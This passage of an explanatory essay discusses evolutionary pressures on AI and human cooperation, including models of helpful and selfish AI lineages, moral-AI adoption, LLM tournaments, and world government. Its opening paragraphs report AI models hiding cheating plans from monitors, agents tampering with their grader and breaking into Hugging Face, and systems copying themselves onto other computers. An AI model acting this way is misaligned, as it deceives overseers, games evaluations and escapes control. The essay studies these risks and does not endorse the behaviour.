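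That works only for dishonesty that developers notice. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao (2026) cite an experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised AI models whenever their written reasoning revealed plans to cheat. Under strong pressure, the models hid their plans and kept cheating. Lo and Zhao also describe a 2026 test at OpenAI involving about 1,200 AI agents. The agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 helped break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

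These agents were not evolving, since none of them had descendants that benefited from the break-in. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that current systems want only what people have programmed into them and would sit idle without a task. But the OpenAI case shows that AI can do serious harm while pursuing a goal people assigned to it, even without an evolved drive to survive.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They accept that evolution did not cause this behavior, but they worry that a system able to copy itself, with differences that its copies inherit, can evolve without a breeder.

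Boudry now thinks that self-replicating AI will probably get loose, by accident or by deliberate release. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs hunting feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. One of his readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails, so feral AI might keep some of the habits that people bred into it. People drove many large animals to extinction, but Boudry treats this as an exception because those animals faced a much cleverer species. Whether people would be in those animals' position depends on how loyal and capable the tame AIs were.

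Both sides support banning the release of AI that reproduces by itself. Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction and think the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. Boudry answers that excessive caution also does harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified rice for cases of blindness the rice could have prevented. It is also unclear how regulators would recognise the danger. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone works out how to measure it.

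### When helping people helps an AI to spread

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to test Butler's idea that machines would be kind because they depended on people. The model follows lineages, families of AI systems that share the same software and equipment. Each member either helps people, which Lo and Zhao call being "aligned", or uses all its resources to copy itself. Members inherit a probability *f* of helping, so in a large lineage *f* is also the share that helps. The model doesn't assume that any member thinks about human welfare.

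Selection can favour selfish AI systems even when all of them depend on people. Suppose a helpful AI leaves two copies in each generation and a selfish one leaves three. The help makes people richer, so they build 10% more data centres, which lets every lineage make 10% more copies. The helpful lineage now multiplies by 2.2 each generation and the selfish one by 3.3, so the ratio between them is still two to three. If the two lineages start at the same size, the helpers make up only 12% of the population after five generations.

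Helping can spread only if people reward the lineages that do it. In the model, people can give helpful members extra resources. If they choose these members accurately enough, the extra resources can favour lineages in which every member helps. The members of a lineage also share software and equipment, so one fault can disable all of them at once. People then choose which members to restore, and can reward the helpful ones by restoring them.

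Suppose a breakdown happens in one generation out of five, and people restore every helpful member and no others. The lineage multiplies by 3 − *f* in a normal generation and by *f* in a generation with a breakdown.

| Share of members that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a breakdown | Total growth over five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
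| 60% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 19.9 |
| All | 2.0 | 1.0 | 16.0 |

A lineage with no helpers grows fastest until its first breakdown and then disappears. Helpers slow growth a little in good years but save the lineage in a bad one, so selection favours a mixture. The best share of helpers is 60%.

The advantage disappears if selfish members can recover too. With these numbers, a lineage with no helpers does best once more than three sevenths of selfish members survive a breakdown. This holds whether people restore them by mistake or the lineage can restore them itself. Lo and Zhao therefore expect helping to decline if AI becomes more independent. It could decline even without better technology, because a growing AI population would have to share a limited number of human repairers.

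People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and even those who leave it to others benefit. This part of the model is less convincing as a forecast, because a government can use taxes to pay inspectors instead of relying on volunteers.

Even if selection favours some help, people may not get enough of it to survive. In the model, selfish AI harms people, and the harm grows as AI becomes more numerous. A lineage might help just enough to be worth restoring while its other members do more damage than the helpers can repair. People have some protection if AI cannot restore itself, because a shrinking human population would then leave more AIs broken and reduce the harm.

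When inspectors make mistakes, only moderate penalties favour real compliance. Mild ones don't deter selfish behaviour, and very severe ones make it worthwhile to merely look helpful or to avoid inspection. The good behaviour that moderate penalties produce fades after they end unless something else rewards it.

The model assumes that all help is alike and that selfish behaviour harms people. Its results concern only what AIs do, not why they do it. A lineage that helps people only because they repair it has no concern for them, and would stop helping if repairs no longer mattered.

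### An AI that cannot cheat

Selection can also act on the people who use AI. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu (2026) studied what happens when people can choose an AI that cannot cheat for them. They point out that such limits can be an advantage as well as the handicap Hendrycks expected, because others can trust someone whose AI cannot betray them.

People in the model meet strangers at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma, in this example with the payoffs used earlier (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect). Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who enjoy mutual cooperation enough to value it at 6 points instead of 3 in this example. They would rather cooperate with a cooperator than cheat one, but they cooperate only if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

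Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Nobody can see who they are, so even when two of them meet, both defect and get 1 point. Their goodwill has no effect, but selection doesn't act against it either, because everyone earns the same.

Now each person can send either a moral AI, which always cooperates, or an unconstrained one, and each can see which kind the other has sent. Conditional cooperators will cooperate with a moral AI, while selfish people will cheat it. If the share of conditional cooperators is *x*, the first of them to adopt a moral AI expects a satisfaction of 6*x*, compared with 1 without it, so adopting it is worthwhile when *x* is above one sixth.

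Some keep an unconstrained AI instead of adopting a moral one. They can still cooperate with moral AIs and defend themselves against everyone else. The table shows the balance at which both choices are equally attractive, and the points each type earns. These points leave out the enjoyment of cooperating, because preferences spread according to material success.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | Their average points | Selfish people's average points |
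|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 17% (one sixth) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first, selfish people and conditional cooperators both earn more than the 1 point they earned without moral AI. But selfish people gain more, so their share of the population grows. As it grows, moral AI becomes less attractive, until conditional cooperators make up only a sixth of the population and nobody uses moral AI. Everyone then earns 1 point again, and there are fewer cooperative people than if nobody had invented moral AI.

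In a version of the model where people can't always see which AI they are facing, moral AI loses its appeal sooner, so more conditional cooperators remain when selection stops. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user cheat, it stays attractive for longer, and fewer conditional cooperators remain than in the original model.

The most important change is letting people refuse to deal with one another. Everyone may then adopt moral AI and avoid anyone who hasn't. Selfish and unselfish people would then earn the same, and selection between them would stop. This resembles the partner choice that helps keep hunters fair. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because the same rules also allow outcomes in which selfish people still do better.

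The model leaves out reputation, which could protect the users of moral AI in practice. Preferences also change slowly as successful people raise children or attract imitators, while companies replace AI products within months. Ao and Wu's result is therefore a better guide to what could go wrong if the model's conditions lasted than to the near future of any product.

### Language models in a tournament

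In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) tested AI models under selection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. They entered models from Google and OpenAI alongside ten simple strategies, including tit-for-tat and one that moved at random. Most tournaments began with two copies of each, for a total of 24 players, and every player played every other.

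After each of five phases, the researchers divided a strategy's average score per move by the average for all strategies, squared the result and multiplied the strategy's population by that square. A strategy that scored 20% above average would grow by about 44% before rounding. The researchers gave the models the rules, the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round. They instructed the models to get as many points as possible and required them to explain every move.

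Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each round because it determines whether cooperation earns more points than defection. The table gives the expected points in a match, ignoring the 30-round limit.

| Chance of ending after each round | Tit-for-tat against itself | Constant defection against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

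In the seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 decisions. They often mentioned how long the match was likely to last and played differently when that changed. Google's Gemini models adapted best. They exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, and in one tournament they overwhelmed OpenAI's model and all but one of their other rivals. OpenAI's models cooperated more consistently, which hurt their results against hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude, which played in only one tournament, was the most willing to resume cooperation after a betrayal and still did better than OpenAI's model.

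Gemini's ruthless play was sometimes misguided. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, it faced a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which defects only in reply to a defection. Gemini defected because it predicted that this opponent, which had defected twice, would probably do so again, but the opponent had only been retaliating against Gemini's own defections.

These results partly support Hendrycks, because a trusting model can lose badly to a ruthless one. But the language models, including the cooperative ones, almost always survived, so selection did not simply reward ruthlessness. The evidence is thin. Each tournament ran only once, with about two dozen players, so chance could have affected which strategies took over. All the models were small or inexpensive versions that companies have since replaced.

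The models also stayed the same from one phase to the next. Payne and Alloui-Cros changed only the number of copies of each, much as customers change how widely products are used when they switch between them. The differences in how readily the models forgave or exploited others came from their developers' work before the tournament began.

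## How competition can be limited, and at what risk

A ban on AI that copies itself would limit competition by excluding one kind of competitor. Living things have limited competition among their own parts for billions of years, and biologists have worked out in some detail how.

### Genes, bees and cancer cells

Early in the history of life, self-copying molecules came together inside cells. Later, cells formed bodies and some insects formed colonies. In each of these steps, which biologists call major transitions, former competitors began to work together, although any of them could still have gained by multiplying at the others' expense. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argued that such alliances can last if something stops their members from competing with one another. A member can then do better only by making the whole group do better.

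Animals that reproduce sexually usually have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and each copy normally has an even chance of getting into any egg or sperm. Some genes increase their own chance, for example by destroying sperm that carry the other copy, and they can spread even if they make animals less healthy. Selection then favours other genes that suppress them. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared an animal's genes to a parliament that stops a few members from profiting at everyone's expense.

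Frank put the general idea into a formula for an individual's fitness, *w*:

*w* = (1 − *ca* − *dz*) × [*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

Here *a* is the effort an individual puts into policing others, *z* is how hard it competes with them, and *ā* and *z̄* are the group's averages. The first bracket is the energy left after policing and competing, which use *c* and *d* per unit of effort. The second is the individual's share of the group's resources, and the third is how well the group does. Suppose average competitiveness is 0.5 and one member competes 20% harder than that.

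| Policing in the group (*ā*) | That member's share (average = 1) | Group's success (maximum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| Half | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Complete | 1.0 | 1.00 |

With complete policing, competing harder brings no advantage. But policing takes effort, and in Frank's model it begins to spread only if *r* < 1 − *c*, where *r* is an individual's relatedness to its group and *c* represents the effort of policing. If *c* is 0.2, for example, relatedness has to be below 0.8. Policing adds little among close relatives, who already restrain themselves, but unrelated members gain a great deal from it. In a later version of the model, *The evolution of competition and policing*, extreme competitors could persist even alongside effective police.

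Honeybee workers police one another because of how they are related. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. On a scale where a worker's own son counts as 1, her relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.5, and her relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4 + 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of males the queen has mated with. With one mate this is 0.75, so workers do better if other workers' sons replace the queen's. With ten mates it is 0.3, and selection favours workers that destroy one another's eggs. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and in experiments their workers remove eggs laid by other workers.

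Frank pointed out that destroying eggs does not by itself make a colony more productive, and that nobody had shown that workers then put more effort into helping it. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, cite later comparisons between related species of social insects. Where workers removed eggs more effectively, fewer workers had active ovaries. Prevention can also make punishment unnecessary. In some stingless bees, larvae can choose to become queens. About a fifth of the females do so, and workers kill them as soon as they emerge. Honeybee workers avoid this waste by raising queens only in special cells.

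Cancer shows why bodies need defences even though their cells are close relatives. Nearly all of a person's cells descend from one fertilised egg, but mutations can make some divide faster than the rest. Most cancers die with their host, but they spread anyway because cells reproduce much faster than people do. As *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* explains, the same kind of selection that built complex bodies can break them down. Damaged cells often self-destruct, and the immune system destroys many of those that don't. Elephants have extra copies of a gene that triggers this self-destruction, and they die of cancer less often than people do, despite having far more cells.

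Ågren and colleagues found enforcement at every level of life they reviewed, from genes to partnerships between species. They acknowledge that their examples come only from places where biologists have looked for it. The best evidence that enforcement can work without kinship comes from the bobtail squid, which uses glowing bacteria to hunt and hide. Each generation collects new bacteria from the sea and suppresses those that do not glow.

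Enforcement has its own dangers. Aktipis (2015) argues in *Principles of cooperation across systems* that larger-scale cooperation needs more sophisticated ways of suppressing cheats, which take more resources. And if competing takes little effort, Frank's model predicts that members under strict policing will compete harder and harder to get round it. If the policing then failed, they would do more damage than members of a group that had never been policed. Frank compared them to deep-sea fish, which explode at the surface because their bodies are adapted to high pressure.

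### Why some agreements hold

Ostrom described a system at the Turkish port of Alanya in which the fishers listed all the good spots, which were far enough apart that a net in one would not intercept another's fish. Each September the licensed fishers drew lots for a starting place, and every day each boat moved one place along, so everyone had a turn at the best spots.

This was easy to enforce because a fisher whose turn it was would find any intruder when he got to the spot. He had a strong reason to object, and the others had reason to support him, since they would want the same help on their own good days. The state still had some part in the arrangement, because the fishers gave copies of the list to the mayor and the local police. In other Turkish fisheries that Ostrom studied, including one in the Bay of Izmir, larger and more divided groups failed to agree on such rules. Alexander's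 imaginary fish farmers would also find it hard to copy Alanya, because nobody can easily see whether a neighbour's filter is running, and one disconnected filter does little harm.

An agreement among countries to protect the ozone layer worked. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A country that gave them up alone would have paid the full cost and received only a small part of the benefit. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has since ratified.

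The Montreal Protocol banned members from trading in CFCs with countries that refused to join, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and richer ones paid into a fund to help them change their factories. It also helped that only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

Scientists can detect cheating on the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals by measuring the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had agreed to stop making it by 2010. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Most agreements are harder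 to keep, because cheating often brings larger gains or leaves no trace that outsiders can measure.

### Three ways to choose the future

Assadi uses both cases as examples of strong multilateral coordination, in which several parties enforce an agreement without any power above them. Such coordination is one of three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, the kind of unchosen outcome that farming may have been. Not all competition leads to such a future. Firms can compete for customers, and politicians for votes, under rules that people set up for that purpose.

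A world government is the most obvious way to meet Assadi's aim, because it could ban practices that would otherwise give an advantage to whoever adopted them. It might, for instance, divide up territory in space so that the most ruthless colonists could not take it all. Countries could create it gradually by handing over their powers, or one country could conquer the rest if its economy grew far faster than theirs. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to 15%. A similar leap by a country that already had 15% could give it nearly all of the world's output.

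Without a world government, countries have trouble making promises that others can trust. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could divide the land 60 to 40 and avoid the war. But the second may fear that the first will use its new territory to demand the rest later, and may decide to fight while it still can.

Countries could deposit money that they would lose by breaking an agreement, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. If a country could gain $5 billion by cheating and would forfeit a $20 billion deposit if caught, the deposit would deter cheating whenever the chance of detection was above one quarter. Deposits still require a trustworthy way to detect cheating. In 2015 a programming contest asked people to write software that appeared to check whether a country was dismantling real nuclear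 warheads but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could approve an object containing very little nuclear material. Rivals who jointly built machines to enforce a treaty might face similar tricks.

The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let people ignore their competitors without losing what they have. Before ships could easily reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life while farmers took over most of the mainland. But protection from attack may not be enough. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi accepts that a race for empty stars could still favour the greediest colonists.

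### How likely it is that all three will fail

Assadi's paper gives a formula for the chance that none of these conditions will hold, but no numbers to put into it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that there will be no world government. If there is none, they think there is a 50% chance that countries will also fail to coordinate strongly enough. If both are missing, they think there is a 40% chance that defence will have no strong advantage. The chance that all three are missing is then:

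0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14

Assadi calls the result a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future, because competition might still get out of control even if one of the conditions held. For instance, a world government could fail to use its powers or collapse. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and stays in control. If there were a 10% chance that it would not, the figure would fall to 0.14 × 0.9, or about 13%. In the interview, Assadi estimated the lower bound at "something like one tenth".

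Ruling out an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence. Someone who gave each of the three conditions a 50% chance of being missing would put the chance of such a future at 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would need to lower each of those chances to about 20%, or be nearly certain that one particular condition will hold.

But the product is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing. Assadi says it is, though this may depend on what "evolutionary future" means. In the interview, Assadi is mainly concerned with whether anyone can choose the future, whatever the result. If nobody can, then almost by definition nobody will. This is less alarming than it sounds, because competition could still lead to a future people would have liked.

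To meet the paper's definition, competition would have to be out of people's control and also push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. It might not push the world that way if good values were only a slight handicap, or if people with those values kept enough slack to live by them. Agreements that fall short of strong coordination might also stop the few races that matter most. Britain's campaign against the slave trade succeeded without a world government or an agreement that every country kept.

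Suppose the chance of an evolutionary future is 60% if all three conditions are missing, and 10% if at least one of them holds. The overall chance is then 0.14 × 0.6 + 0.86 × 0.1, or 17%. If the 10% were only 1%, the overall chance would be about 9%, which is below the supposed minimum of 14%. The calculation shows which beliefs an estimate depends on, but it needs five guesses instead of three.

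### The danger of having no rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government could become a tyranny that nobody could escape. Soviet leaders could see that life was better in other countries, which helped persuade some of them to change course. In a global tyranny, there would be no better-run country to see or flee to, and no foreign rival to punish the regime for falling behind. Its leaders could hold on to power by following the rule "Avoid all change".

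Caplan guessed a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. These guesses are no firmer than Assadi's, but together they suggest that uniting the world to avoid an evolutionary future could easily create a danger as large as the one it removed.

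The technologies that might help humanity choose its future could also help a tyrant stay in power. Assadi suggests that very capable AI could enforce laws and preserve a society's values indefinitely. He also suggests that longer lives could let leaders rule without being replaced by successors who disagree with them, whereas in the past even the most secure dictators died. Assadi takes this risk seriously and does not recommend creating a world government.

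Carlsmith raises a related concern about the wish to control the future in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He points out that people who fear AI with slightly different values should, by the same reasoning, fear other people, whose values also differ from theirs. Each person or country might then want to take control before anyone else does, and that race could be more dangerous than the competition it was meant to end. Carlsmith puts some of his hope in liberal habits such as respecting boundaries and sharing power, which people can practise without agreeing on the best future.

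Hanson thinks a government strong enough to manage competition everywhere is more likely to decay than to become tyrannical. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that competition explains most large trends in history better than anyone's plans do. He thinks such a government would probably forbid people to settle other stars, because distant colonies could become rivals. It would also slowly become less effective, as he believes complex organisations do, and civilisation would eventually decline with it. In a reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias, he adds that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only reliable remedy for such decay. A world government, like the world culture he worries about, would have no rival to replace it.

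Even some supporters of global government see this difficulty. Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, argues that the next major transition should join all of humanity in one cooperative organisation. He accepts that selection cannot produce such an organisation the way it produced bodies, because there will never be a population of competing world governments. He hopes that people can foresee what would fail and avoid it. But people have often been wrong about how new institutions would work, and they would have no other world government to compare this one with.

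Hanson's case is weaker on how fast such a government would decay, because some villages in Switzerland and Japan have managed shared land under their own rules for centuries. But those villages had neighbours to learn from and were small enough for people to notice problems. Decay also might not free anyone from a tyranny, since a government can become worse at feeding people while remaining good at suppressing revolts.

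Hanson is also less troubled than Alexander by what competition might change. He imagines descendants who communicate by text, speak less and gradually lose interest in music, and he does not think this would be terrible enough to justify a desperate gamble. He recommends testing reforms on a small scale and spreading those that work, rather than seeking one grand solution. This approach suits hospital records or welfare programmes, but it is less useful in an arms race, because a country that disarms as an experiment may not survive.

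### Rivalry inside a government

A world government would end wars between countries, but people would still compete to run it. When Lenin died in 1924, the Soviet Communist Party had no legal opponents, and its leaders fought one another for power. Stalin controlled appointments and used them to fill the party with people who owed him their jobs. He defeated his main rivals and later had most of them killed. This contest rewarded skill at gaining power within the party, which is different from skill at governing or concern for the public.

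Ostrom pointed out that setting up a government doesn't settle who makes the enforcers do their job, because the government also has to keep its promises. Bodies have a similar problem, since immune cells can themselves become cancerous.

In Frank's model, small differences in strength are enough to shift most of the policing to the strongest members, who can most easily spare the resources. Ågren and colleagues likewise note that enforcement takes less effort when one side is much more powerful. A squid can use its power over its bacteria to make them useful, and it gains nothing by wasting them. Human rulers don't always need their subjects as the squid needs its bacteria. Rebels with foreign sponsors, for example, had less reason to spare local children. A world government with machines to do its work and fight its battles might need very few people.

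Elections, independent courts and regional governments can make rivalry inside a state less harmful by rewarding politicians who please voters and letting some officials restrain others. But they work only while the losers accept the result and the winners don't change the rules. Under a world government, there would be no outside power to turn to if the winners did change them.

Countries that share power through treaties still compete for advantages. After the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, the United States obtained exemptions that let its strawberry growers use it for years longer. The growers worried about losing business to farmers in countries with later deadlines. Such disputes can weaken an agreement, but no party can take control of the whole system by winning one.

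Partly for this reason, Assadi is more hopeful about helping countries coordinate than about creating a world government. Better ways to check and enforce agreements could also make war less likely, however likely an evolutionary future is. They would not stop a dangerous practice that nobody had foreseen, or that a powerful country refused to give up. But a treaty on one chemical or one kind of weapon leaves countries free to differ in most other ways, so people in a badly governed country can still see that others live better.
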